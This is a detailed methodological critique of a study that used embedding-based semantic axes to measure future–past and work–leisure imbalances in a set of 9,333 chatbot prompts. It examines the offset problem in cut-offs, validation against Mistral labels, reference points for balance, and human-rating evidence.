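It is unclear whether the published 85.8% is a share of all 9,333 prompts or only of those that remained after filtering. De Dampierre and colleagues define the shares without mentioning the filter, but the accompanying map has the empty circle. The four quadrants add up to 100%, so if the filter removed any prompts, the percentages exclude them. The paper doesn't give the number that remained.

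### The comparison with Mistral

To choose the coefficient, de Dampierre and colleagues compared the axis scores with labels from a language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. They asked it to label each text as "leisure", "work" or "None", and also as "future", "past" or "None". They then checked how often its labels matched the side of the axis on which the text's score fell.

Agreement rose as the circle grew, as de Dampierre and colleagues expected if the prompts near the centre are the uncertain ones. Beyond a certain size, agreement fell because so few prompts were left. In one case only seven remained, so each changed label would move the rate by 14 points, and two disagreements lowered it to about 70%. The team settled on a coefficient of 0.25, which they say gave the best results for the two axes. They plot the agreement rates but don't state the rate at 0.25 in the text.

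Choosing the coefficient that gives the best agreement and then reporting agreement on the same prompts makes the method look better than it is. Some of the apparent improvement at 0.25 could be due to chance in this dataset. It would be fairer to choose the coefficient using half of the prompts and measure agreement on the other half.

Lopsided shares also produce a lot of agreement by chance. Two classifiers that each assigned 85.8% of prompts to the future at random would agree on about 76% of prompts (0.858² + 0.142² = 0.756). The 70% from the seven remaining prompts is no better than that, and 80% on a larger set would be only a modest improvement on guessing.

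The "None" option is a bigger difficulty. Mistral could answer that a prompt concerned neither the future nor the past, but a cutoff at zero puts every prompt on a side. The paper doesn't explain what happened to the prompts that Mistral labelled "None", and the agreement rate depends heavily on this. In another invented set of 1,000 prompts, the two methods give these results:

| Mistral's label | Number of prompts | On the axis's future side | On the axis's past side |
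|---|---|---|---|
| Future | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Past | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| None | 800 | 700 | 100 |

The axis puts 850 prompts, or 85%, on the future side. Agreement is perfect, 200 out of 200, if a researcher leaves out the "None" prompts, but only 20% if the researcher counts them as disagreements. By Mistral's labels, only 15% of all the prompts concern the future, so even perfect agreement on the prompts with a clear direction would not support a claim that 85% of the dataset is about the future.

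The radius filter is a rough substitute for "None", because it lets the method leave some prompts unclassified. But it uses one circle for both axes, while Mistral could label a prompt "None" for time and still label it "work". A separate band around zero on each axis would match Mistral's options more closely.

De Dampierre and colleagues also report that agreement was best for texts of about 10 to 30 tokens, and that agreement on future and past dropped between 27 and 39 tokens. They conclude that shorter documents give better agreement, but the lower end of the best range suggests that very short texts did worse. Pretraining documents are usually far longer, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about how the axes would perform on them.

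No person labelled the prompts for this comparison. Mistral could make mistakes, and two automatic methods can agree because they share an error, for example if both treat any mention of new technology as a sign of the future. De Dampierre and colleagues use the comparison to tune a cheaper method against a more expensive one. It is reasonable evidence that the two methods agree more when weak scores are left out, but it doesn't establish that either is right.

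### Men, women and business

In an appendix, de Dampierre and colleagues tried two more axes, one from men to women and one from politics to business. They mapped the men–women axis against time, work–leisure and politics–business, and the politics–business axis against time. The dataset leaned towards men, business, the future and work. They also report that men were more associated with the future than women were, and that women were more associated with leisure, relative to work, than men were.

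The last result is relative, so most prompts on the women's side could still lean towards work. For example, if 80% of the prompts on the men's side and 70% of those on the women's side leaned towards work, women would still be more associated with leisure than men. The appendix describes the results in words and doesn't give the sizes of the differences.

These maps combine two distinctions, as a measure of association must, but they place every prompt on the side of men or women, even one that mentions no one, such as a request to fix a spreadsheet formula. If the embedding model links spreadsheets and programming with men, thousands of technical prompts will fall on the side of both men and work. The map would then show men linked with work even if the dataset never described a man at work.

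A researcher could check whether the link between women and leisure comes from the embedding model by keeping only the prompts that refer to women or men and redrawing the map. Searching for gendered nouns and pronouns, which Derner and colleagues counted in Spanish datasets, would find most of these prompts. If the link disappeared, it probably came from the embedding model. De Dampierre and colleagues write that anyone using the method to study bias needs to understand the embedding model's biases, and that separating these from biases in the data requires more research.

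### An earlier exercise with French book titles

The software had been used on training data before this study. In February 2024, Hugging Face's *Exploring a Public Domain dataset with Visual Topic Modeling* described a similar analysis of French books whose copyright had expired. The full dataset holds 289,000 books from the French National Library, dating from 1600 to the middle of the 20th century, and the organization PleIAs had released it for training language models. However, the published code embeds only a sample of the titles, so the results don't describe the text of the books.

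One axis ran from "c'est à propos d'un individu unique" (it is about a single individual) to "c'est à propos de la société" (it is about society). The other ran from "c'est artistique" (it is artistic) to "c'est politique" (it is political). The article also mentions an axis from future to past. It warns that a cosine similarity of 0.3 "does not mean much". Its author set the threshold for the empty circle by hand.

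The article reports 51.1% for art and individuals, and 66.4% for art and the past. It concludes that material about art is more related to individuals than to society, and more to the past than to the future. If these percentages are shares of all the titles remaining on each map, as the caption suggests, most of the artistic titles fell on the sides of individuals and the past. But the percentages don't show that art differs from politics in this respect, because political titles could lean the same way, and the article gives no figures for them.

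The study attributes the results to 19th-century art drawing on antiquity and to titles often including the artist's name. The second point shows a weakness of using titles. A catalogue with a painter's name in its title may score as being about an individual even if most of its pages discuss a movement, a technique or the art market. Scoring the full text could put the same book on the other side of the axis.

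The article also states that its opposites are a choice. A book can be both artistic and political, or concern both the past and the future, but the author separated them for the sake of the example. Treating work and leisure as opposites in the later study is also a choice, since a prompt about organizing an office party belongs to both.

### Changing defaults and later use

Users of the package have to choose the poles and the coefficient, and its published examples vary widely. Bunkatopics' *Topic Modeling using Transformers and advanced visualization*, from an early release, used single words, with "past" at one end and both "future" and "futuristic" at the other. Bunkatopics' *Advanced Topic Visualization*, which documents a later release, replaced these with sentences such as "this is about women" and "this is about men", and set the coefficient to 0.5. The *Getting Started* guide uses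 0.2. Two people who copied settings from different examples would keep different documents from the same corpus, so their percentages wouldn't be directly comparable.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with other poles, another embedding model or human readers, or to have published a later study applying Bunka's axes to a pretraining corpus. Bunka, the organization behind the software, promotes the axes as a way to investigate possible biases and filter datasets, using a map of data from IMDB, a film database, as its example. De Dampierre and colleagues made the package and the study's code public, and they report that scoring a dataset of this size takes a few seconds, so the main cost of a proper check would be paying people to read the prompts.

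## What is the imbalance measured against?

De Dampierre and colleagues counted a prompt as being on the future side if its axis score was above zero. That count is correct only if a text that favours neither pole scores zero. Calling the resulting 85.8% an imbalance also requires some idea of what share would be balanced.

### Why a neutral text need not score zero

A text scores zero only if its embedding is equally similar to both pole sentences, and a text unrelated to either can still be slightly closer to one. These small errors would cancel out over a large corpus if their directions were random. But embeddings are often anisotropic, meaning they crowd into one region of the space instead of pointing in all directions, and the errors then tend to go the same way. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) describes sentence embeddings from BERT-family models as a narrow cone around the corpus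 average. Unrelated texts in such a cone have similarities of 0.4 to 0.7 instead of 0.

Crowded embeddings have a large component in common. Let m be the average embedding of a big, evenly balanced collection of texts, and let u be the axis a − b rescaled to length 1. Each document's embedding d is m plus a remainder r, which makes the document different from the average. If d has length 1, its axis score is

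d · u = m · u + r · u.

The second term is positive for some documents and negative for others, and it averages zero. The first term is the same for every document, and it is the offset of an average text. The pole sentences contain the common component too, but subtracting one pole from the other removes it only from the axis, not from the documents. Writing out the axis gives

m · u = (m · a − m · b) / ‖a − b‖,

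so the offset is zero only if the texts are, on average, equally similar to both pole sentences. When the poles have a similarity of 0.96, the axis has a length of 0.28. Texts that are on average just 0.01 more similar to the future sentence then have an offset of 0.035.

Whether 0.035 matters depends on how widely the scores spread. Suppose that an invented model's axis makes an angle of 87 degrees with m, that the remainders spread evenly over 200 dimensions, and that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A perfectly balanced collection then gives these results:

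| Average similarity of two random texts | Offset | Standard deviation of the scores | Share on the first pole's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.067 | 59% |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.059 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 76% |
| 0.7 | 0.042 | 0.039 | 86% |

Crowding is harmful because it lengthens the common component and limits how much documents can differ. The angle of 87 degrees is ordinary, since two directions picked at random in 200 dimensions typically differ from a right angle by three or four degrees.

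The bottom rows may be too pessimistic for current embedding models. Developers usually train these models to place matching sentences close together and others farther apart, and *Correlation Is Not Enough* notes that such training reduces anisotropy. De Dampierre and colleagues don't report the average similarity between their prompts under UAE-Large-V1, the embedding model they used for the axes.

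### How large an offset would produce 85.8%?

If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share above zero is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution below z. A share of 85.8% therefore requires a mean score 1.07 standard deviations above zero, and a share of 76.8% requires 0.73. Offsets of these sizes would make evenly balanced prompts score as 85.8% "future" and 76.8% "work".

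The mean score is the offset plus the real average lean, and the share depends only on their sum. The published figure for the future is therefore compatible with very different datasets:

| Offset, in standard deviations | Real lean towards the future | Future share with the cut-off moved to the offset |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 1.57 | 94% |
| 0 | 1.07 | 86% |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 72% |
| 1.07 | 0 | 50% |
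| 1.50 | −0.43 | 33% |

In the last row, the dataset leans towards the past. This is unlikely because an offset of 1.5 standard deviations would be very large, and people mostly ask chatbots for help with things they haven't done yet. An offset of half a standard deviation is much more plausible, and it would cut the future share to 72%.

The figure of 1.07 assumes a bell curve and a count of all the prompts. It would change if the radius filter had removed some of them, but the ambiguity would remain. More data wouldn't resolve it, because an offset moves every score in the same direction regardless of the size of the corpus.

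### What the study means by centring

De Dampierre and colleagues write that their axes needed no normalization, "but we centered around 0 for better readability". They don't explain how they centered them. They may have drawn the plot with zero in the middle, which would not change the scores and would leave the offset in the percentages. Or they may have subtracted the average score from every prompt's score, which would remove the offset.

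The second possibility is hard to reconcile with the results. If the average score is zero, the positive and negative scores must cancel out. With 85.8% of prompts on the future side, the 14.2% on the past side must lie about six times as far from zero on average. Similarly, the leisure prompts would have to lie 3.3 times as far from zero as the work prompts. Both could happen if a few prompts leaned extremely strongly towards the past and towards leisure, but scores that followed a bell curve would split about 50 to 50.

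The software also suggests that only the drawing is centred, not the scores. In Bunkatopics' *Bourdieu API*, the code takes the scores from a helper function and applies the radius filter without subtracting anything, so only the helper function could centre them. Bunka's code for an interactive map, in a copy on Hugging Face, finds the score furthest from zero on either axis and draws both axes from minus that value to plus that value. This puts zero in the middle of the screen, and the code calculates the percentages by counting the scores above and below zero. The example in Bunkatopics' *Advanced Topic Visualization* sets options for the radius and the percentages, but none for centring. The published percentages therefore very probably include the offset, whatever its size.

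### Why subtracting the corpus's own mean fails

Subtracting the mean is a common treatment for anisotropy, so it is a tempting way to remove the offset. But the mean score of a corpus contains the corpus's lean as well. Suppose two corpora have an offset of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.05. One is balanced, and the other leans towards the future by 0.05 on average:

| | Balanced corpus | Future-leaning corpus |
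|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Future share, cut-off at zero | 73% | 95% |
| Future share after subtracting the corpus's own mean | 50% | 50% |
| Future share after subtracting the offset | 50% | 84% |

With a cut-off at zero, both corpora appear to lean towards the future. Subtracting each corpus's own mean score makes them look identical, so this procedure would find no imbalance in any corpus with symmetrical scores. Subtracting the mean embedding from every document before scoring has the same effect, because each document ends up on the same side of zero either way.

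When scores are skewed, counting the documents on each side of the mean can even indicate an imbalance in the wrong direction. For example, if 900 documents are neutral and 100 score 0.2 higher because they concern the future, the mean is 0.02 above the neutral score. After centring, 90% of the documents fall on the past side, though none concerns the past.

Average similarity, the usual check on whether centring has worked, is also unreliable. *IsoScore* (2021) shows that subtracting the mean brings the average similarity of random pairs down to about zero, however unevenly the points are distributed. *CASE* (2025) uses a related measure, the similarity of each embedding to the average embedding, when it reports that subtracting a vector spread its embeddings out. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) reports that even subtracting the mean and dividing by the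 standard deviation doesn't fully remove anisotropy. It also warns that deleting the directions that dominate the embeddings, which is a stronger treatment, may discard useful information. In a corpus that leans heavily towards the future, one of the deleted directions could be the one that represents that lean.

### Three ways to find the right cut-off

The easiest remedy is to score a set of neutral texts and use their average as the cut-off. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) does something similar for words. It estimates the average similarity of unrelated words from 1,000 random samples and subtracts it from its other measurements. Without such a baseline, a similarity of 0.95 looks high even in a model where random pairs average 0.99.

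For a semantic axis, though, the neutral texts can't be a random sample of the corpus, because their average would again include the lean. Someone has to choose them, and the choice matters because encyclopedia sentences about granite may have a different offset from requests that begin with "Write" or "Explain". The set also can't be small. If neutral scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the average of 100 texts has a standard error of 0.005, which is enough to move a share near 50% by about four percentage points.

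A researcher could write each prompt twice, for example once about next year's budget and once about last year's, and use the midpoint of the two scores as the cut-off. This avoids having to find neutral texts. Repeating it for many subjects would test whether one cut-off works for all of them. If the midpoint is much higher for software prompts than for cooking prompts, no single cut-off is right for both.

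A second remedy is a hand-labelled calibration set. Readers label a sample of the corpus as future, past or neither, and the researcher places the cut-offs at the scores where the labels change. This ties the scale to what people understand by the two poles, and two cut-offs can leave a band between them for documents that concern neither. At one prompt a minute, 500 labels take a reader a little over eight hours. The method is weak for rare categories, because if 5% of the prompts concern the past, a random sample of 500 contains only about 25 of them. Some documents with scores near a cut-off will still fall in the wrong category, so the final share needs a correction for errors.

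The third remedy is a background corpus, which the null model in FrameAxis also requires. It shows whether one body of text leans further towards the future than another, without anyone having to find the neutral point. If both have the same offset, it cancels:

(offset + lean₁) − (offset + lean₂) = lean₁ − lean₂.

This works for average scores but not for shares. Suppose a corpus leans half a standard deviation further towards the future than a balanced background. With no offset in the scores, 69% of the corpus and 50% of the background count as future-leaning, a gap of 19 points. If an offset raises every score by 1.5 standard deviations, the shares become 98% and 93%, and the gap shrinks to about four points although the texts haven't changed. It is safer to compare averages, or to put the cut-off at the background's median score so that the background's share is always 50%.

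The hand-labelled set is the best choice for an absolute claim, such as that 85.8% of the prompts concern the future. A background corpus suits the weaker claim that one dataset leans further than another. Neutral texts make a good first check, because a high average score among them would show at once that zero is the wrong cut-off.

### When a comparison of two corpora goes wrong

Two random halves of one dataset will have nearly the same offset, and two sets of chatbot prompts of similar length probably will too, but a set of prompts and a set of web pages may have different offsets. The common component m reflects everything that a collection's texts share, including their format, length and style, so a change in any of these can shift the scores on an unrelated axis.

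Even text from a single source can change over time. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) studied three pretraining corpora made from Common Crawl, with text collected from 2013 onwards. They embedded documents from each year and measured the distance between that year's average embedding and the 2013 average. The distance grew almost every year in all three corpora. Within a single corpus, it reached roughly the 2013 distance between two of the corpora, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC.

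Part of the change was unrelated to what people were writing about. The median document grew longer over the years, and when Common Crawl widened its coverage in 2017, the number of websites doubled in one corpus and tripled in the other two. Thomas and colleagues also found that the embeddings had mostly moved together, with little change in their density. That kind of movement would change an offset.

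Still, the distances combine movement in all directions, and a particular axis could be at right angles to most of it. Some of the movement must also reflect real changes in subject matter, which an axis should detect. The drift is a good reason to check the offset separately in each corpus, but it doesn't show that the offset for future and past has changed.

Differences in the mix of formats call for a similar check. Suppose that 60% of forum posts and 90% of manuals score on the future side, in both of two corpora. One corpus is 80% forum posts and 20% manuals, and the other is the reverse:

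0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%

0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%

The 18-point gap comes entirely from the mix of forum posts and manuals. If manuals concern the future, because they describe what the reader will do next, the second corpus does contain more text about the future. If manuals merely have a higher offset, the gap is an error, and the researcher should compare forum posts with forum posts and manuals with manuals. Hand-labelling a few dozen manuals would help decide between these explanations.

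### What share would count as balanced?

Even if a careful calibration confirmed the 85.8%, the figure would not show an imbalance, because an even split between the future and the past is not a natural target. There is an obvious argument for equal numbers of documents about women and men, since each group is about half of humanity. But much text concerns neither the future nor the past, a collection of history books reasonably leans towards the past, and requests for help lean towards the future because the person asking usually still has something to do.

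A developer could choose among several other references. A corpus could match the world, for instance the way people divide their time between work and leisure. It could match a population, such as the subjects that a cross-section of the public would write about. It could match expected use, meaning the requests that the finished model will receive. Or it could meet a norm on which the people responsible have agreed. With invented figures for each reference, the 76.8% share for work looks quite different from one to the next:

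| Reference | Invented work share | What 76.8% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The world: hours spent on work, out of all hours of work and leisure | 55% | 22 points too much work |
| The population: subjects chosen by a cross-section of the public | 65% | 12 points too much work |
| Expected use: requests to the finished model | 85% | 8 points too little work |
| An agreed norm: equal amounts | 50% | 27 points too much work |

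Real-world frequencies can serve as a reference only for things that can be counted, which excludes future events. A corpus that matches those frequencies also reproduces existing inequalities. For example, if 80% of a country's engineers are men, 80% of the engineers in a matching corpus will also be men, which violates a norm of equality.

Using a population as the reference requires deciding whose interests count. The 9,333 prompts probably came partly from contributors to a community project and partly from language models, so there is no reason to expect their shares to match the interests of the public or even of chatbot users.

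A developer who wants a model to perform well has the most reason to measure imbalance against expected use. Thomas and colleagues describe an early handwriting recognition contest in which the training samples came from Census workers and the official test samples came from high-school students. Systems with an error rate below 1% on writing like that in their training data did substantially worse on the students' writing. But use changes over time. Thomas and colleagues also trained small language models on web text from single years and tested them on other years. The models predicted text from nearby years best, and did worse when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. The experiment tested the effect of when text was written, not whether it was about the future, but the result implies that a reference based on use needs regular updating. Use can also depend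 on the data. If a model gives poor advice about leisure because it saw little text on it, people will stop asking, and the record of their requests will then seem to justify the shortage.

A norm can be something other than a proportion, such as enough text about each century for the model to answer basic questions about it. A large corpus could meet that norm with a 14% share for the past, while a small one could fall short with 50%. Setting a norm is difficult because whoever sets it has to defend it to people who would have chosen another.

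The choice of reference also affects how much calibration the axis needs. If the reference is a log of real requests, a researcher can score the log and the training prompts on the same axis, and the offset will mostly cancel because both consist of prompts. If the reference is a survey of how people spend their time, the researcher needs a calibrated absolute share and an argument for comparing hours with documents, since an hour in an office may produce far more text than an hour at the beach.

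### Defining the concept before scoring it

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that researchers should state what they want to measure before they measure it. Many quantities, such as socioeconomic status, are constructs, which researchers can't observe directly and must infer from things they can. An operationalization is the procedure that turns a construct into a number. It always involves assumptions, and anyone who treats the number as the construct itself won't notice where the two differ.

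They give an example from American healthcare, where some programmes offer extra help to patients with complex needs. To select the patients, hospitals used models that predicted future costs as a stand-in for needs. But Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than other patients with the same needs. In one model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black. Even if the cost figures had been exactly right, the selection would still have been unfair, because the models predicted cost instead of need.

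De Dampierre and colleagues describe their result as more information about the future than about the past, but their procedure counts documents with positive scores. "Information about the future" could mean forecasts, plans, unfinished tasks or new technology, and each meaning would give a different share. It is also unclear whether to count information in documents or in words. Counting documents gives a long report on last year's harvest the same weight as a one-line question about tomorrow's weather.

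Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the concept it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish it from reliability, the degree to which repeated measurements agree. The axis score is almost perfectly reliable, because the same model and the same sentences always produce the same numbers, including the same offset. Validity takes more work to establish, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. Applied to the time axis, they suggest these checks:

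| Aspect of validity | Question | A check for the time axis |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Do travel plans fall on the future side? |
| Content | Does the procedure cover the concept, and only the concept? | Do forecasts, plans and unfinished tasks all score towards the future? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the same concept? | Do the scores match the labels of careful readers? |
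| Discriminant | Does it pick up other concepts? | Do questions about old and new technology score differently when neither mentions time? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related things that the procedure didn't use? | Do texts with more future dates score higher? |
| Hypothesis | Does it support well-founded claims about the concept? | Does science fiction score further towards the future than historical fiction? |
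| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Does removing "excess" future text mostly remove technical prompts? |

The study's results pass the first check, since its travel cluster is on the future side, but they don't settle most of the others. De Dampierre and colleagues cite agreement with Mistral's labels as evidence of convergent validity, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with an unvalidated measure can create a false sense of security. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that judge text, as Mistral did in this study.

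*Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) shows that the recommended order is practical. It proposes a language-based measure of how much search engine rankings reinforce gender stereotypes. The paper first defines this construct using research in social psychology, then examines the measure's reliability and validity.

Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness formulas are really about values rather than mathematics, because people hold different and sometimes conflicting views of what fairness is. "Balance" in a training corpus is similarly contested. Labelled prompts can settle whether zero is the right cut-off for the 85.8% figure, but no embedding can settle whether the prompts should match expected use instead of a 50–50 split. Using a cut-off at zero with an implied target of 50% hides that second question in a formula, where the people the model will affect are unlikely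 to find it.

### Does an exploratory map need a norm?

A defender of the method could reply that these requirements are too strict for a map. De Dampierre and colleagues present their software as a tool for exploring data, and they chose the two axes arbitrarily. People often explore a dataset without knowing in advance what to look for, and requiring them to define every concept first would prevent the surprises that make exploration worthwhile.

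The reply works for the map. A constant offset shifts all the points equally, so their order and the distances between them don't change. The travel prompts stay close together and further towards leisure than the prompts about employees, wherever zero is. A user who clicks on a cluster and reads its prompts relies on the text rather than the cut-off.

The percentages, however, depend entirely on the cut-off. De Dampierre and colleagues call them "measures of imbalance" and conclude from their maps that the dataset is "biased towards the concepts of future, business, men and work". Supporting these claims about the dataset requires both a calibrated zero and a stated reference. A researcher can still explore the data first. After noticing an unexpected cluster, they can define the concept it suggests, choose a reference and then measure the concept's share in documents that were not used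 to find the cluster.

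## How well do axis scores match what readers say?

No one appears to have compared scores on a future–past axis with human readers' judgments of prompts, so the evidence comes from other axes and other texts. Most of it concerns single words. Axis scores for words match people's ratings moderately well on average, but the match varies greatly between scales. Far fewer studies have tested whole documents, and results in the most direct test ranged from below chance to fairly good. Even a weak score can help produce a sound estimate of the share of documents in a category if readers label some of the documents.

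### Single words

In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) compared word axes with people's ratings of familiar things. They chose nine categories, such as animals, cities and first names, and 17 features, such as size, danger and cost. They tested 52 category-feature pairs, each with 25 raters. The size axis, for example, averaged the nine differences between "large", "big" or "huge" and "small", "little" or "tiny".

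The median correlation between scores and ratings was 0.47. Scores and ratings put 65% of pairs of items in the same order, where guessing would give 50%. Correlations ranged from −0.15 for the cost of cities to 0.94 for the gender of first names, and half lay between 0.21 and 0.65.

Disagreement among the raters explains little of this. When Grand and colleagues split the raters in half, the two halves' ratings typically correlated at 0.94. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the median correlation between axis scores and ratings only to 0.52. People largely agree about which cities are expensive, but the axis scores did not match their ratings. Each axis needs its own test, because success with the gender of names is no evidence that an axis for time will work.

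The experiments support the subtraction central to the method. When Grand and colleagues used only one end of each scale, the median correlation fell to 0.06.

### Words in context

In *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022) built axes from groups of opposed adjectives, with about ten adjectives at each pole. They used BERT, a language model that gives a word a different embedding in each sentence. Many sentences fit an adjective and its opposite equally well, so they picked sentences in which BERT gave the adjective's synonyms a higher probability than its antonyms.

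The researchers first checked whether each axis was internally consistent. They removed one adjective at a time from a pole, rebuilt the axis from the rest and computed the cosine similarity between the missing adjective and the new axis. The adjective should fall on the side it came from. The consistency score averages these similarities, counting a similarity as negative when the adjective falls on the wrong side. An axis passes if neither of its poles has a negative average.

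| Embeddings | Average consistency | Axes that passed, out of 723 |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, an older model with one embedding per word | 0.101 | 503 |
| BERT, random sentences | 0.084 | 393 |
| BERT, random sentences, z-scored | 0.111 | 468 |
| BERT, selected sentences | 0.101 | 436 |
| BERT, selected sentences, z-scored | 0.133 | 512 |

Z-scoring means subtracting the average from each number in an embedding and dividing by the standard deviation. It helped both versions of BERT but slightly lowered GloVe's consistency. Lucy and colleagues took the averages from about 370,000 words of Wikipedia, so z-scoring reduces crowding without removing the imbalance in the corpus being studied.

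Even the best version failed on 211 axes, or 29%. The failures included directions such as east and west, and BERT also struggled to separate "lower-class" from "upper-class". Before scoring any documents, a researcher could run the same test on a dozen paraphrases of "this is about the future" and "this is about the past". A failure would be a good reason to abandon the axis, but a pass would show only that the two sets of sentences differ consistently.

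Lucy and colleagues then asked three students to judge the axes. For each of 11 occupation categories, the students saw the poles that each of the five methods placed closest to the category, and ranked the methods by how well the poles fitted. Z-scored BERT with selected sentences had an average rank of 1.97 and GloVe had 3.49, while random ranking would give 3. Because the students only compared the methods with each other, the ranks don't measure how often a method's results were right.

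"Unhealthy" was one of the best-fitting poles for health occupations. Texts about doctors often mention illness, even though doctors are not especially unhealthy. Lucy and colleagues call embedding distances a "foggy window" because closeness can reflect any kind of association. If text about women scores towards "unpleasant", it may describe unpleasant things that happen to women, or its writers may dislike women. An axis for time has the same weakness, since a prompt about the history of science fiction could score towards the future.

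### Groups of reviews

Kwak and colleagues' human evaluation of FrameAxis tested its descriptions of groups of documents. They sorted restaurant reviews into eight groups by sentiment and subject (service, price, food or ambience). For each group, they showed 15 crowdworkers two sets of ten antonym pairs, one with the largest significant effects and one chosen at random. They asked which set better described, for example, a positive review of ambience.

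The workers chose the FrameAxis set 87.5% of the time for bias and 75.0% of the time for intensity, where guessing would give 50%. For bias, all 15 workers chose it for positive reviews of service, but only ten did for negative reviews of price. If all 15 had guessed, at least ten would have chosen it about 15% of the time, so the result for that group is weak. For intensity, workers tended to prefer the random set when it included an easily understood pair such as positive and negative.

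The question was about a type of review, so workers could answer it without reading any reviews. It tested whether FrameAxis finds plausible scales for a group of reviews, but not whether it places each review correctly on those scales.

Kwak and colleagues also compared the scores with the sentiment labels in the dataset. The axis from bad to good separated the average positive review from the average negative one better than almost all of the other 1,620 axes. But averages can differ clearly even when individual scores are unreliable. Suppose the scores in two groups of 400 reviews follow bell curves whose averages are half a standard deviation apart. The gap is about seven times its standard error, yet a random positive review scores higher than a random negative one only 64% of the time. A share of documents depends on the scores of individual documents, so it needs a test on individual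 documents.

### Questionnaires as poles

Psychologists have done the most work on scoring whole texts with sentence embeddings. Their main method, contextualized construct representation, starts from a questionnaire that measures a construct such as depression. A researcher embeds the questionnaire's statements, averages the embeddings and computes the cosine similarity between that average and each text's embedding (Plank, Zlomuzica and colleagues, *From prediction to measurement*). A high similarity is supposed to mean that the text expresses the construct.

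A text can also score highly because it sounds like a questionnaire. Teitelbaum and Simchon (2025), in *Neural text embeddings in psychological research*, compare ways of building such measures, and Plank and colleagues credit them with a remedy, the anchored vector. This is a semantic axis with statements that affirm the construct at one pole and statements that deny it at the other. Both sets are written in the style of a questionnaire, so subtracting one pole from the other should remove most of that style.

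Teitelbaum and Simchon recommend questionnaire-based measures for texts that resemble the questionnaire in content, such as answers to a related question. Web pages and requests for computer code are not much like "this is about the future", so the method may work less well on them than results from psychology suggest. Teitelbaum and Simchon also propose correlational anchored vectors, which learn a direction from labelled examples instead of pole sentences. This requires a large and reliable set of labels, and the direction can reflect anything that happens to predict them. Plank and colleagues give the example of a model that detects depression partly from signs of the writer's gender. A direction learned from labelled prompts could similarly measure technology instead of the future.

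Psychologists usually check these scores against questionnaires that the writers filled in. In a study by Luongo and colleagues, correlations with a depression questionnaire reached 0.87 when participants picked words from a list and 0.81 when they wrote short phrases, compared with 0.59 for paragraphs embedded whole.

Luongo and colleagues also report that axes beat VADER, a sentiment tool that combines fixed word values with a few rules, by 0.22 on paragraphs about depression. They took the best result from several axes and several ways of combining sentences, but ran VADER only on whole texts. The gap implies a result of about 0.57 for VADER, close to the 0.59 for the best axis on whole texts. For worry, the axes clearly beat VADER even on whole texts.

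A questionnaire measures how the writer feels, which can differ from what the text is about. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026), which averages word embeddings over a person's posts, therefore treats its scores as a measure of how prominent a construct is in the language. Labels from readers are better suited to measuring a corpus, but they must record which side of the axis a text belongs on. One set that Plank and colleagues use contains 11,042 Reddit sentences that three people labelled as relevant or irrelevant to symptoms of depression. A sentence counts as relevant whether the writer reports a symptom or denies having it, so these labels could test whether a text uses an axis at all, but not which side it belongs on.

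### Court records and expert readers

The most direct test of document scores against readers comes from Mutaf, Ylandilolu and Atari (2026), in *Quantifying Cultural-Psychological Constructs in Four Centuries of Ottoman Court Registers*. They scored Istanbul court records for honor, individualism and collectivism. For each construct, they translated questionnaire statements into Ottoman Turkish and wrote five sentences that agreed with each statement and five that opposed it. A record's contrast score was its average similarity to the statements and agreeing sentences, minus its average similarity to the opposing sentences.

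Three annotators with training in Ottoman history independently labelled 440 records, marking each construct as present, absent or uncertain. Mutaf and colleagues compared the majority label with the axis scores using the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that a random record with the construct scores higher than a random record without it, so scores assigned by chance would give about 0.5.

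| | Honor | Individualism | Collectivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records labelled "present" | 7% | 84% | 19% |
| Agreement among annotators (0 = chance, 1 = full) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| AUC of three models adapted to the records | 0.65–0.70 | 0.42–0.56 | 0.53–0.73 |
| AUC of the best model without that adaptation | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

No embedding model was best for all three constructs, and picking the best one after seeing the labels inflates the results in the bottom row. A model's performance on other tasks was a poor guide to how well its axis scores matched readers' labels. One adapted model, given a one-sentence summary, ranked the correct record first among 5,272 about 92% of the time, but its AUC was only 0.56 for individualism and 0.53 for collectivism.

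The highest-scoring records suggest why. All ten of the top records for individualism were about freeing enslaved people, and similar records dominated the top scores for honor. Mutaf and colleagues see a connection with individualism, since a freed person gains a separate legal status, but they warn that the honor scores may reflect the set phrases used in such records. This fits the argument in *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) that embedding measures mix the intended construct with topic, style and authorship unless researchers validate them explicitly. Reading the top ten documents takes minutes and can reveal a problem that a percentage doesn't show.

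A time axis could match readers' judgments much better on short English prompts, because Ottoman legal language is difficult material and honor is harder to recognize than a reference to next week. But the evidence is limited. Grand and colleagues compared word scores with people's ratings for 52 combinations, and Mutaf and colleagues tested three constructs on one set of 440 documents.

### From an imperfect score to an honest share

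Correlation and AUC measure only whether scores put documents in the right order. Adding the same offset to every score changes neither, but can greatly change the share of documents that score above zero. *The Prediction-Measurement Gap* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study that used embeddings to find psychological questionnaires with misleading names. The results looked plausible, but the cut-off for calling a questionnaire problematic was largely arbitrary.

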